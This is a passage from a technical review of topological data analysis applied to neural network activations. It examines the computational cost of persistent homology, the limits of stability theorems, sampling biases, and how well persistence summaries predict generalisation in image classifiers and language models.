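Computing persistent homology up to dimension 7 for 50 points took longer than computing it up to H1 (loops) for 2,000 points, which is why most studies of activations stop at loops. Cavities and higher-dimensional holes among thousands of neurons therefore remain largely unexamined, and their absence from a paper is not evidence that they are unimportant.

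These timings also cast doubt on a common claim about the method's limits. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025) write in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* that conventional persistent homology is limited to networks with fewer than a few hundred nodes. However, the experiment they cite timed the comparison of two graphs, which can involve a slow matching of one diagram's points to the other's. Computing a single diagram is much faster. Bauer's benchmark did not use a functional graph, and timings vary with the data, but the results suggest that H1 for a few thousand neurons can be computed on an ordinary desktop.

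GPUs speed up the computation further, but not enough to analyse a whole language model. Ripser++, a GPU version of Ripser by Zhang and colleagues, ran up to 30 times faster than the original and used as little as half the main memory. Bauer later adopted their method of skipping pairs that need no additions, and his timings already include it, so his speedup and theirs overlap. If the work grows with the number of triangles, even a thirtyfold speedup allows only about three times as many points.

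### Leaving out the longer distances

Bauer could complete the 50,000-point run because he ignored every distance above 0.15, which by his counts kept about 2.2 million of the 1.25 billion possible edges. The diagram is exact up to the cut-off but shows nothing beyond it. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, the ring's loop appears at 0.4 and does not close before the cut-off, so it has no death or lifetime to average. In a functional graph, a cut-off removes whatever the weaker correlations contribute, and Songdechakraiwut and Wu warn that the choice of threshold can change a study's outcome.

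Stopping at the enclosing radius loses no information. This radius is found by measuring the distance from each point to the point furthest from it, then taking the smallest of these distances. At that threshold, one point has an edge to every other, so triangles through it fill every loop, and larger thresholds don't change the summary. How much computation this saves depends on the data. In the ring, the enclosing radius is 0.7, which is also the largest distance, so stopping there saves none. It will save little in a functional graph if every neuron is nearly uncorrelated with at least one other.

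Approximate filtrations drop edges across the whole range of distances. Zhang and colleagues say this introduces a multiplicative error in the lifetimes, but they consider such filtrations necessary for large point clouds in higher dimensions. The error bound requires a true distance, so for correlations an analyst should use √(1 − corr²) instead of 1 − |corr|. Conclusions based on small differences in average lifetime may not hold under the approximation.

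Some methods also discard triangles but still compute H1 exactly. *Computation of degree-1 persistent homology on larger point-clouds* (2023) uses a reduced Vietoris–Rips filtration. For each edge, the method finds the points closer to both ends than the ends are to each other, sorts them into connected groups, and keeps one triangle per group. *The distilled Vietoris Rips filtration for persistent homology* (2024) builds on this with an algorithm that needs less memory. The 2023 method uses search structures for points in Euclidean space, and its tests include shapes placed in ten dimensions. Such structures tend to lose their speed advantage on activation vectors, which usually have hundreds or thousands of entries.

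### A shortcut that never fills a triangle

Songdechakraiwut and Wu avoid both the triangles and the cut-off. Their method, persistent graph homology, uses only the nodes and edges of the functional graph, so no triangle ever fills a cycle. It starts with all the edges and removes them in order of increasing correlation. Removing an edge in the spanning tree splits a component, and removing any other edge breaks a cycle.

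A graph of M neurons gives M − 1 values for components and 1 + M(M − 3)/2 for cycles. Sorting the edges is the slowest step. The method compared two graphs with thousands of nodes and millions of edges in about one second on a laptop processor.

The drawback is that "cycle" no longer means a hole. For the ring, the method returns correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 for the components and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 for the cycles. Suppose instead that A, B and C all correlate with one another at 0.6, and that D correlates with C at 0.6 and with A and B at 0.3 (invented numbers, which real activation vectors could produce). The method returns the same two lists. Yet in the Vietoris–Rips filtration the ring has a loop from 0.4 to 0.7 and the second arrangement has none, because the triangle ABC fills as soon as its sides appear.

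The number of cycles depends only on the number of neurons, so all the information is in the correlations, sorted into those on the spanning tree and those off it. This may be a useful description of a network, but it is not evidence that its neurons form rings.

The experiments used small networks. Songdechakraiwut and Wu trained 80 image classifiers on each of three datasets, 20 with each of three techniques for limiting overfitting and 20 with none. They built the graphs from the last two hidden layers, which had 192 neurons in one design and 384 in the other two, and left out the third design's convolutional layers. An algorithm sorted each dataset's 80 graphs into four groups without using information about how the networks were trained. The groupings scored 0.78, 0.87 and 0.88 on the three datasets, where 1 means that every group contains only networks trained the same way. Average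 accuracy was the same for all four kinds of training, so the groupings show that training technique affects the correlations but don't show that the correlations explain accuracy.

On the third dataset, a standard comparison of Vietoris–Rips diagrams did better, at 0.98. Comparing the correlation matrices directly did much worse, at 0.32 to 0.51, but this was a weak baseline because it matches neurons by their position in the list, and the tenth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the tenth neuron of another.

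### The limit is on points, not parameters

All these counts depend on the number of points. A model's number of parameters (adjustable weights) affects its running time and the number of entries in each activation vector, but not the number of triangles. An analyst who treats each prompt as a point can therefore study a very large model with a small point cloud.

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, give an example that uses only twelve points. They asked Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, which month falls four months after a given month, once for each month of the year. The model's internal states at the month's name, one point per question, formed a loop that lasted from layer 5 to layer 14. At the last token of the question, a loop appeared at layer 21 and lasted until layer 32. Twelve points have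 only 66 pairs and 220 triangles, so finding these loops takes very little computation.

Using prompts rather than neurons as the points also changes which question the analysis can answer. The loop shows that the model arranges the months in a circle, but not which neurons produce that arrangement or how neurons correlate. A cloud of prompts therefore cannot test Ballester and colleagues' proposal about weakly correlated neurons, however large the model is.

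For their main experiments, Gardinazzi and colleagues used zigzag persistence, which follows holes from layer to layer instead of across distances. In each layer, they linked every prompt to its four nearest neighbours and filled in the triangles and higher simplices. Between adjacent layers, they inserted the complex of simplices that both share. Complexes in this sequence can lose simplices as well as gain them, hence the name. Holes are born and die at particular layers, so a long-lived loop is one that survives many layers.

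They applied this to four models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 16 sets of 500 prompts, and found four phases:

- In the early layers, many loops form and soon vanish, as the model rearranges the prompts rapidly.
- The middle layers produce the loops that last longest.
- The later layers make relatively few, short-lived adjustments.
- The last two or three layers rearrange the prompts again.

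Models with up to 70 billion parameters showed the same general pattern. A run with 10,000 points, each with 4,096 coordinates, took about two hours on the hardware used.

Gardinazzi and colleagues also used the phases to choose layers to delete. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, deleting ten of Mistral's 32 layers chosen this way lowered its score from 62.4 to 53.2 per cent. Deleting ten layers chosen by simpler measures of similarity between layers lowered it to 38.2 per cent. For Llama 2 the simpler measures did better, at 44.0 against 37.4 per cent, and for Llama 3 both approaches chose the same layers. The summary is a workable guide to which layers matter less, but it is not consistently better than the simpler measures. Deleting a layer also changes much more than the loops, so the drop in score cannot show that the loops mattered.

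Zigzag persistence discards distances as well as relations between neurons. Each prompt is linked to its four nearest neighbours however far away they are, so a layer could increase all the distances between points by the same factor without changing any complex. With about six or more neighbours, the whole cloud also tends to form one component, leaving no separate components for H0 to track.

Malhotra and colleagues kept the distances and the ordinary Vietoris–Rips filtration, and limited the number of points instead. They fine-tuned TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion), Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture, training small additions to each network while its original weights stayed fixed. The 750 prompts formed three clouds of 250 points in each of five layers, and they computed H0 and H1 on overlapping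 samples of 160 points. Each sample has fewer than 700,000 triangles whatever the model's size, and all the experiments ran on a single workstation.

Malhotra and colleagues measured how fast the shape changed by computing the distance between the H1 diagrams of successive saved versions of a model. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, the change was more concentrated in the first third of training than chance would explain, based on a test that shuffled the order of the versions. The rate of change peaked around steps 15 to 20 in Gemma and steps 5 to 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. They link the earlier peaks to model size, but four models that also differ in design and prior training are too few to isolate the effect of size.

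They also found that the persistence entropy of H0 fell in three models and rose in Phi-3, the only one that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Phi-3 was also the only model whose rate of refusing harmful prompts clearly increased, to between 8 and 40 per cent. Its earlier training may explain both results, but this is a guess because they tested only one such model.

The entropy values are weak evidence of structure. A sample of 160 points has 159 finite deaths, so its entropy cannot exceed ln 159, or about 5.07, in the natural logarithms used in this study. Random points with no structure reached about that value, and the fine-tuned models came close to it. The random points also produced about 238 loops, so a large number of loops is not by itself evidence that a model has organised its prompts.

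The evidence is weakest for the claim that the three kinds of training data have distinguishable effects. When Malhotra and colleagues repeated the early part of training three times for each kind of data, in three of the models, they could not tell the kinds apart (p = 0.92 to 0.998). The differences they report appear later in training, where they had only one run for each kind of data. Swapping the labels of single runs cannot change the test statistic, so their permutation test cannot show whether those differences exceed the ordinary variation between runs.

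## Checking that the summary is stable under sampling

To limit computation, most published diagrams are computed from a sample of a network's neurons, a sample of its possible inputs, or both. Different samples from the same network would give a different diagram and might lead to a different conclusion. Papers often address this concern by citing a theorem that persistence diagrams are stable, but the theorem covers only some of the changes that sampling makes.

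### What the stability theorem guarantees

The theorem measures the difference between two diagrams by their bottleneck distance. A pairing matches each point in one diagram with a point in the other or with the diagonal, the line on which birth equals death, and any points left over in the other diagram are also matched with the diagonal. The distance between two paired points is the difference in their births or in their deaths, whichever is larger. The distance from a point to the diagonal is half the point's lifetime. Each pairing has a largest distance, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest of these over all pairings.

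Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012) proved a general stability result in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*. For a fixed set of points, it implies that if no distance between two points changes by more than ε, the Vietoris–Rips diagram moves by at most ε in bottleneck distance. This is because a triangle present at threshold r has no side longer than r. Under the new distances, no side is longer than r + ε, so the triangle is present by that threshold. The same argument works in reverse and for simplices of every dimension, so each simplex enters the two filtrations at thresholds that differ by at most ε.

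In the earlier ring of four neurons, the loop was born at 0.4 and died at 0.7. If the analyst adds more images and no correlation changes by more than 0.02, the new diagram must contain a loop born between 0.38 and 0.42 that dies between 0.68 and 0.72. Ballester and colleagues point out that this argument also applies to the correlation distance, because it does not require the triangle inequality.

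For H0, the number of neurons fixes the number of deaths, so the guarantee extends to the average death. Each death in the sorted list moves by at most ε, so their average does too.

### Dropped neurons, outliers and other distances

The general theorem can also compare clouds with different numbers of points. Every point must then have a match in the other cloud, and ε is the largest difference between a distance in one cloud and the corresponding distance in the other. Dropping a neuron therefore changes the summary little if a near-duplicate stays in the sample, but otherwise ε can be large and the theorem guarantees very little.

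Suppose the ring's network has a fifth neuron, E, whose output is the sum of the other four, which have equal variance in this invented example. E correlates with each of them at about 0.79, so it connects to all four at a distance of 0.21. When the sides of the ring enter at 0.4, triangles through E fill the loop immediately, so the diagram for all five neurons has no loop. An analyst whose sample missed E would instead report a loop with a lifetime of 0.3.

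Outliers also make the bound much looser. If the distance between one pair of neurons changes by 0.5 and millions of other distances stay the same, ε is 0.5, and the theorem allows every point in the diagram to move by up to 0.5. Skraba and Turner (2020), in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams*, call such bounds very pessimistic with respect to outliers.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a conclusion will hold under a different formula. The two formulas for correlation distance yield the same loops, but which loop persists longer can depend on the formula. The following example compares the original ring with an invented second one.

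| Ring | Correlation of neighbours | Correlation of opposites | Lifetime under 1 − \|corr\| | Lifetime under √(1 − corr²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A study that linked longer lifetimes to better generalisation would favour the original ring under one formula and the second ring under the other. Ballester and colleagues leave open which distance is best for a given architecture. They mention Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, as one alternative.

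### Averages over all the points

A persistence summary can change a lot even when the bottleneck distance is small. Suppose, as an invented example, a diagram has one loop with a lifetime of 0.3, and a new sample adds nine loops with lifetimes of 0.01. Each new loop lies 0.005 from the diagonal, so the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is 0.005. But the average lifetime falls from 0.3 to (0.3 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.039, and the persistence entropy rises from 0 to about 1.5 bits.

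Making the new loops smaller lowers the average lifetime further. With lifetimes of 0.0001, the bottleneck distance is only 0.00005, but the average falls to about 0.030. The average depends on the number of loops, which can jump when the distances barely change. H0 avoids this problem as long as the set of neurons stays the same.

A stricter measure of the change in a diagram is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which adds up the distances between all matched points instead of taking the largest. In the example with nine loops of lifetime 0.01, it is 0.045. Skraba and Turner show that bottleneck stability is the weakest guarantee in this family, and they prove stronger ones for several constructions, including Vietoris–Rips complexes. Even these stronger guarantees do not make the average lifetime stable, because the 1-Wasserstein distance also shrinks towards zero as the nine loops shrink.

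In *On the Spectral Synthesis of Lipschitz Vectorizations of Persistence Diagrams*, Fanning and Aktas (2026) sort the common summaries by whether they are Lipschitz, meaning that the summary never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the diagram. The Betti curve, which plots a Betti number against the threshold, is Lipschitz when one measures changes by the area between curves. The persistence image, which turns the diagram into a grid of pixel values, is also Lipschitz. Persistence entropy and the set of summaries known as persistence statistics are not.

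According to *A Class of Topological Pseudodistances for Fast Comparison of Persistence Diagrams* (2024), persistence statistics consist of averages, variances and quantiles of the births, deaths, midpoints and lifetimes, together with the number of points and the entropy. It reports that they did best in a survey comparing ways of turning diagrams into vectors on machine-learning tasks. Ballester and colleagues also got their best results with summaries of this kind, the averages and standard deviations of births and deaths. An analyst who follows this evidence will often choose a summary with no general guarantee of stability, and then has to show that the number of short-lived loops stays much the same across samples.

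### How Ballester and colleagues drew their samples

Ballester and colleagues sampled both inputs and neurons. They drew 2,000 images uniformly from the training set and kept them fixed. They then gave each neuron an importance score, the number of those images on which it had the largest absolute activation in the network. They drew a neuron with a positive score with probability equal to its score divided by 2,001, and split the remaining probability of 1/2,001 equally among the neurons that scored zero.

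They drew 3,000 neurons without replacement, computed the H0 and H1 diagrams, and repeated this 20 times for each network. This gave 20 values for each summary, which they combined by bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 new sets of 20 with replacement. They intended the result to approximate the summary of the whole network.

The score favours neurons with large outputs, which is odd for a study of correlations, since correlation ignores scale. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's answers and all the correlations unchanged, but the neuron will tend to have the largest output on more images. Two networks that compute the same function and have the same functional graph can therefore give different samples.

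How much this affects the sample depends on the number of winners. Each image has one winner, so at most 2,000 neurons can have a positive score, and at least 1,000 of the 3,000 places must go to neurons that never won. Those neurons have so little combined probability that the draw will almost certainly include all the winners before it fills the remaining places. Each sample therefore consists of nearly the same winners plus a uniform draw from the other neurons. With 100 winners, the sample would be close to uniform, but with 1,500, half of it would be neurons selected for their large outputs, and the same ones would appear in all 20 samples.

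Bootstrapping shows how much a summary varies between samples of this kind, but it cannot reveal an error that all the samples share. In an invented and extreme case, a network of 300,000 neurons consists of 150,000 identical pairs, with no correlation between neurons from different pairs. Half of the H0 deaths are at 0 and half at 1, so the average death is 0.5. A uniform sample of 3,000 neurons will contain both members of only about 15 pairs, which gives an average death of 0.995. Twenty such samples would agree to within a few thousandths, and all would be too high by almost 0.5.

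The size of this error also depends on network size. In a network of 150,000 neurons built the same way, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 pairs and give an average death of 0.99. The true average is 0.5 in both networks, yet their samples would differ by a small and highly repeatable amount.

### Correlations that arise by chance

Using too few inputs pushes the average death in the opposite direction. Even if two neurons are independent, their correlation over m inputs will typically be about 1/√m in size by chance, which is 0.022 for 2,000 inputs and 0.14 for 50.

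Ballester and colleagues justify sampling the inputs by the law of large numbers, because the measured correlation between two neurons converges to the true one as the sample grows. For any single pair, 2,000 inputs are plenty. But H0 records the shortest links that connect the neurons, so it depends on the pairs whose measured correlations happen to be largest. Each of 3,000 neurons has 2,999 possible partners. If chance correlations are roughly normally distributed, the largest of a neuron's 2,999 will be about 3.6 times the typical size.

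| Inputs | Typical chance correlation | Largest for one neuron | Approximate H0 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.96 |

The true value in the last column is 1 in every row because these neurons are independent. The figures for 50 and 200 inputs include a small correction because the normal approximation slightly overstates large correlations in small samples. If an analyst tested two networks with no correlations, using 50 inputs for one and 2,000 for the other, their average deaths would differ by about 0.4.

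The stability theorem guarantees little here because its ε is the largest error over all pairs of neurons. For 3,000 independent neurons (4.5 million pairs) and 2,000 inputs, ε is about 0.12, more than five times the typical error.

Many real activations are far from normal, which can make the problem worse. Suppose each of the 3,000 neurons is active on two of the 2,000 images, chosen at random, and its activation is the same on both. Two neurons that share one of their images correlate at about 0.5. Each neuron will share an image with about six others, so its largest chance correlation is about 0.5, as high as it would be for normally distributed activations with only 50 inputs. Sampling affects strong correlations less. If two neurons with normally distributed activations truly correlate at 0.9, the error with 2,000 inputs is typically about 0.004.

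Ballester and colleagues tested one large change of inputs by recomputing the diagrams from test images of a single class at a time. They compared these with the original diagrams for the networks with the highest and lowest accuracies, and most looked similar. This suggests that the diagram does not depend on the mix of classes, but a similar appearance does not show that the averages agree closely enough to rank networks.

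### Repeated training runs

A summary can also change because networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights if they start from different random values. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained 100 copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on a standard set of small images in ten classes, varying only the random seed that set the initial weights.

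They used input point clouds of 1,000 test images. A convolutional layer produces one vector for each position in an image, and they kept only the longest one, so each image contributed one point per layer. They compared the diagrams of different layers using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which is related to the 1-Wasserstein distance but quicker to compute.

The pattern of distances between layers was much the same across seeds. A layer's distances to the other layers of its own network correlated at about 0.91 on average with its distances to the layers of another network. The distances were also stable across ten random batches of 1,000 images, where the standard deviation of each distance was less than 17 per cent of its mean.

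This is good evidence that the diagrams reflect something reproducible, but that something may largely be the architecture, which all 100 networks shared. The distances formed a grid-like pattern that other researchers had seen with a different measure and attributed to ResNet's shortcut connections between layers. A correlation of 0.91 between lists also doesn't mean the values were equal. A study of the generalisation gap needs a summary that stays the same when only the seed changes but differs between networks with different gaps. This experiment tested only the effect of the seed.

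Purvine and colleagues also checked whether the distance would detect real damage to a layer's point cloud. They deleted principal components (the main directions in which the points vary) and measured how far the diagram moved. They counted a change as detectable only if it exceeded the average distance to the same layer in the other 99 networks. Sensitivity depended heavily on the layer's depth, and they concluded that the distance failed the test. The distance may therefore be stable partly because it misses differences that matter.

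Other studies can use the same baseline, the distance between the diagrams of two networks that differ only in their seed. If two networks trained with different methods have diagrams no further apart than this, the diagrams give no evidence that the training method made a difference.

### Noise in many dimensions

Input point clouds often have few points and many coordinates. Malhotra and colleagues used samples of 160 prompts, and each internal state of a model such as Mistral 7B has 4,096 coordinates. Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) studied this situation mathematically in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*. They took a fixed number of points whose true shape occupies only a few dimensions, added independent noise to every coordinate, and let the number of coordinates grow.

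As the number of coordinates grows, noise comes to dominate the distances between points. In a Vietoris–Rips filtration, the error in the H0 diagram grows in proportion to the square root of the number of coordinates. The loops in H1 appear at ever higher thresholds, far from their true positions, but their lifetimes stay bounded. Every loop can therefore be matched to the diagonal within a bounded distance, so the bottleneck distance between the true and noisy H1 diagrams also stays bounded. An analyst who checked only the bottleneck distance could miss how far the loops had moved.

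*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) shows how noise in high dimensions can hide a loop. Its example is a circle of radius 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 added to every coordinate. The noise alone typically puts two points about 0.5 apart in two dimensions, but about 2.5 apart in 50 dimensions, which is more than the circle's diameter. In 50 dimensions, persistent homology can no longer distinguish the true loop from spurious ones.

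Hiraoka and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to project the data onto a few rescaled principal components. They prove that the points in the persistence diagram then stay within a bounded distance of their true positions. But their analysis also shows that noise largely determines the result of the projection when the number of coordinates is large, so a bounded error does not mean that the method has recovered the true loop. Damrich and colleagues add that the method requires the analyst to know the true number of dimensions.

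They propose linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring distance by random walks on the resulting graph. Two points are close if many short routes connect them, so one stray link across the circle has little effect on the distances. These distances recovered the loop in 50 dimensions and did better than the alternatives on several artificial datasets. They also recovered the expected loops in data on gene activity in dividing cells. They are a reasonable alternative to try on activations, though they may not work as well there.

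The analogy with noise is limited because the weights and the input fix a network's activations, so there is no measurement error. The "noise" here is variation unrelated to the structure that the analyst is looking for. The theorem assumes that noise is independent and equally strong in every coordinate, and this variation may not satisfy that assumption.

Neuron point clouds have a similar problem. If unrelated, independent variation makes up half of each neuron's variance, every correlation halves. The ring's loop then moves from (0.4, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.85), and its lifetime falls from 0.3 to 0.15. Adding more inputs does not restore it, because the correlations really are weaker.

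### Checks to run

The inputs are the easiest thing to vary. An analyst can recompute the summary on several separate sets of inputs of the same size, then repeat this with half and twice as many inputs. If the average death value keeps rising as inputs are added, chance correlations are still affecting it. Networks being compared should receive the same number of inputs, and preferably the same ones.

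For input point clouds, it is better to draw these samples without replacement. An ordinary bootstrap sample repeats some inputs and contains about 63 per cent of the originals. Each repeated input is at distance 0 from its copy, which adds an artificial death at 0 in H0.

The sampling of neurons needs the same check, with samples of increasing size and at least one drawn uniformly instead of by importance. For H0, the analyst can often compare the samples' diagrams with the diagram of all the neurons. For H1, a summary that is still changing at the largest feasible sample size should not be presented as a property of the whole network.

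The analyst can convert a diagram from 1 − |corr| to √(1 − corr²) without recomputing it, by replacing each birth or death value x with √(1 − (1 − x)²). Trying Spearman correlation requires a new diagram. If the ranking of the networks changes with the formula, the paper should report that alongside the main result.

To get a baseline, the analyst shuffles each neuron's values across the inputs, independently of the other neurons. This preserves how often and how strongly the neuron fires but removes its real relationship with other neurons. The baseline therefore handles rarely active neurons, which the 1/√m estimate does not. If the average death is lower in the real network than in all of 99 shuffled versions, a result this low would have a 1 in 100 chance if the neurons were independent. Passing this test shows little, because neurons that receive the same signals will usually correlate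 even before training. Shuffling is mainly useful for showing what value the summary would take without any structure, much as Malhotra and colleagues did with random points.

Finally, researchers should report an interval for the summary and state which sources of variation it includes. Repeating the calculation with new inputs and new neurons each time gives an interval for one trained network. A claim about an architecture or a training method also requires several training runs, because multiple diagrams from one network do not show how the summary varies between networks. Loops in the same diagram are not independent observations either, since they share neurons and distances.

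*From Persistence to Survival* (2026) offers a formal test for comparing diagrams. It borrows the survival curve from medical statistics, which here plots the share of features whose lifetime exceeds each value, and uses these curves to test whether diagrams differ and estimate by how much. The curves are also sensitive to short-lived features. In the example with nine small loops, the share with a lifetime above 0.1 falls from 100 to 10 per cent. A significant difference between two curves may therefore reflect only a change in the number of tiny loops, so the analyst should repeat the test on new samples from the same network to see how often it finds a difference where there is none.

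## How well activation summaries predict generalisation

A summary that stays the same from sample to sample helps predict generalisation only if it also differs between networks that generalise well and networks that do not. Three studies from 2019 to 2022 looked for such differences in neuron point clouds, all using image-recognition networks. Corneanu, Madadi and Escalera worked on all three studies, which form one developing line of research, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

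### Loops during training

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2019), in *What does it mean to learn in deep networks?*, tracked the loops in a network's functional graph during training. After a given epoch (one pass through the training data), they joined every pair of neurons whose correlation exceeded a threshold T, then counted the loops. As T falls, the graph becomes denser, and the number of loops rises and then falls. They recorded where the count peaked.

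They trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The peak moved towards sparser graphs as training went on, which means the loops formed among more strongly correlated neurons. It reached its lowest density at epoch 80 and then moved back slightly. After epoch 80, training accuracy kept rising while test accuracy fell slightly, the usual sign of overfitting.

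This suggested a way to decide when to stop training without looking at test data. The analyst compares the peak's position at successive epochs and stops training once the peak has moved backwards by more than a small amount ε. In LeNet, an early network, trained here to read handwritten digits, the peak was below 0.5 at epoch 4, at 0.738 at epoch 8, 0.732 at epoch 30 and 0.702 at epoch 50. The paper's supplement calls these values densities, but they match the VGG16 result only if they are correlation thresholds, since a higher threshold gives a sparser graph.

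The curves appear to show a single training run of each network. Many quantities drift steadily during training, so two turning points that coincide are weak evidence of a link. The rule also depends on ε. LeNet's peak fell by only 0.006 between epochs 8 and 30, so a small ε could stop training much earlier than a larger one, and an analyst who chooses ε by checking test accuracy is still using the test set. Corneanu et al. say in their abstract that they show that a network can generalise and, "most importantly, why this is the case", but two curves that turn at the same epoch cannot establish why.

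### Estimating test performance without test images

In 2020 Corneanu and colleagues moved from studying single networks during training to studying many trained networks. They trained six image classifiers on four datasets, two networks to detect small facial muscle movements in photographs, and two to label every pixel of a scene. They varied the learning rate and used 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the available data to produce a wide range of generalisation gaps.

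They then left out one trained network at a time, fitted the gap to the average lifetime and midlife of the loops in the others, and used the fit to estimate the omitted network's test performance. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Task | Lifetime only | Midlife only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 11.86 | 9.89 | 8.45 |
| Detecting facial movements | 6.62 | 4.90 | 5.52 |
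| Labelling pixels | 5.43 | 7.07 | 4.60 |

The paper reports an average error of 3.83 for midlife on the facial task, but the errors for its two networks, 4.02 and 5.78, average 4.90. Even with the corrected figure, midlife alone had a lower error on this task than both summaries together.

A rough calculation suggests that these estimates are less accurate than measuring performance on a labelled test set, although Corneanu and colleagues call them equally accurate. Suppose a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on n random test images will miss the true value by about 32/√n percentage points on average. About 14 labelled images are therefore enough to match an error of 8.45 points, and the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set reduce the error to about 0.3 points.

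An error of 8.45 points is also hard to judge without knowing how much the gaps varied. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 34 points (also invented), an analyst who guessed the average every time would be wrong by 8.5 points on average. Corneanu and colleagues do not report this baseline, but they do report that the gap correlated at −0.76 on average with lifetime and at 0.82 with midlife. A correlation of 0.82 means that the errors around a fitted line are about 57 per cent as large as those from guessing the average, at least for the networks used to fit the line. The summaries carry information about the gap, though far less than a modest test set would.

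Leaving out one network is an easy test because the fit still includes others with the same architecture and dataset. Corneanu and colleagues also tried leaving out a whole dataset. For the four object classifiers with results on both tests, the average error rose from 7.2 to 10.5 points. Predictions were worst for a small network with four convolutional layers, with errors of about 22 points on both CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and a subset of ImageNet. On the facial task the error hardly changed, at 5.3 points, so how well the method transfers to new data varies widely.

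Two details of the design make the results look better than they would in practice. First, Corneanu and colleagues reported only training runs that scored above 50 per cent, and they skipped runs with extreme gaps, which somebody estimating an unknown gap could not do. Second, they lowered the learning rate whenever test performance stopped improving, so the left-out network's test results affected its training, although the estimates themselves did not use them.

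### Competition networks and rival measures

Ballester and colleagues improved on this design in 2022 by using networks that other people had trained and by comparing persistence summaries with rival measures. The organisers of a 2020 competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, had trained the networks to have different gaps. One task had 96 networks similar to VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10. The other had 54 network-in-network models, trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

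They tried eleven combinations of persistence summaries, computing each from H0, H1 or both, which gave 33 linear models per task. To score a model, they split the networks in half at random, fitted the model on each half and tested it on the other. They did this five times and averaged the ten scores.

The score was R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error from guessing the average gap. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Typical errors are about 66 per cent as large as those from guessing the average when R² is 0.56, and about 26 per cent as large when it is 0.93.

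| Measure | What it captures | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best persistence summaries | Position and spread of births and deaths | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Interpex | Consistency of internal representations | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize | Robustness to altered training images | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BrAIn | Properties of a graph of internal representations | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The last three rows are the competition's winning entries. Persistence summaries came second on both tasks. No other measure ranked that high on both, and Interpex did not usefully predict generalisation on CIFAR-10. But the top measure on CIFAR-10 scored far higher than persistence summaries, and it uses no topology. On SVHN, the difference between persistence summaries and Interpex was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

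The best model on CIFAR-10 used 16 predictors: the averages and standard deviations of births and deaths, plus their squares, for both H0 and H1. Four of them describe H0 births, which are always zero, so 12 remain, fitted on 48 networks at a time. Overfitting does not explain the score of 0.56, because it lowers R² on networks outside the fit. Twelve normally distributed predictors with no relation to the gap would score about −0.4 on the other 48 networks.

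The number of predictors causes other problems. The ten scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Ballester and colleagues also chose the best of 33 models using the same scores they reported, which tends to overstate how well the chosen model would do on new networks. With only H1 and without the squares, the score fell to 0.37. That simpler model scored best on SVHN, so the two headline scores belong to different models.

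The coefficients of the larger model are also hard to interpret. Over a narrow range, an average death and its square are almost linearly related, so many pairs of coefficients give nearly the same predictions, including pairs with opposite signs. A good score from this model therefore does not show that a higher average death goes with a smaller gap.

### Networks of the same depth cluster together

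When Ballester and colleagues plotted the gap against the average death, the networks clustered by depth. The clusters corresponded to networks with six, nine and twelve convolutional layers on SVHN, and to networks with one and three blocks of such layers on CIFAR-10. Ballester and colleagues say that depth strongly influences the gap, so a summary that only distinguishes one depth from another can predict a good deal of it.

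Pooling the clusters also reversed the association. Within each SVHN cluster, a higher average death went with a smaller gap, but across all 54 networks, it went with a larger one. An invented example with two networks at each of three depths shows how this can happen.

| Depth | Average deaths | Gaps, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 and 0.25 | 4 and 3 |
| Second | 0.30 and 0.35 | 7 and 6 |
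| Third | 0.40 and 0.45 | 10 and 9 |

At each depth, the network with the higher average death has a generalisation gap 1 point smaller. But a line fitted to all six networks rises by about 2.6 points for every 0.1 of average death, with an R² of 0.77. Anyone who used that line to improve a network would lower its average death, which is the wrong direction.

Ballester and colleagues reply that, on both tasks, networks of the same depth perform better when their average death is higher and the standard deviation of their deaths is lower. This answers the objection that depth accounts for the whole pattern, but the evidence is scatter plots, not a separate R² for each depth, and dividing 54 networks among three depths leaves about 18 at each. Networks of the same depth can also differ in other ways that affect both the deaths and the generalisation gap. The CIFAR-10 networks, for instance,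 varied in their number of dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. A regression that controls for such differences would be stronger evidence.

### Testing the explanation step by step

Ballester and colleagues propose a four-step explanation for H0, in which a high average death indicates weak correlations, which lead to more distinct features, then greater expressive power and finally a smaller generalisation gap.

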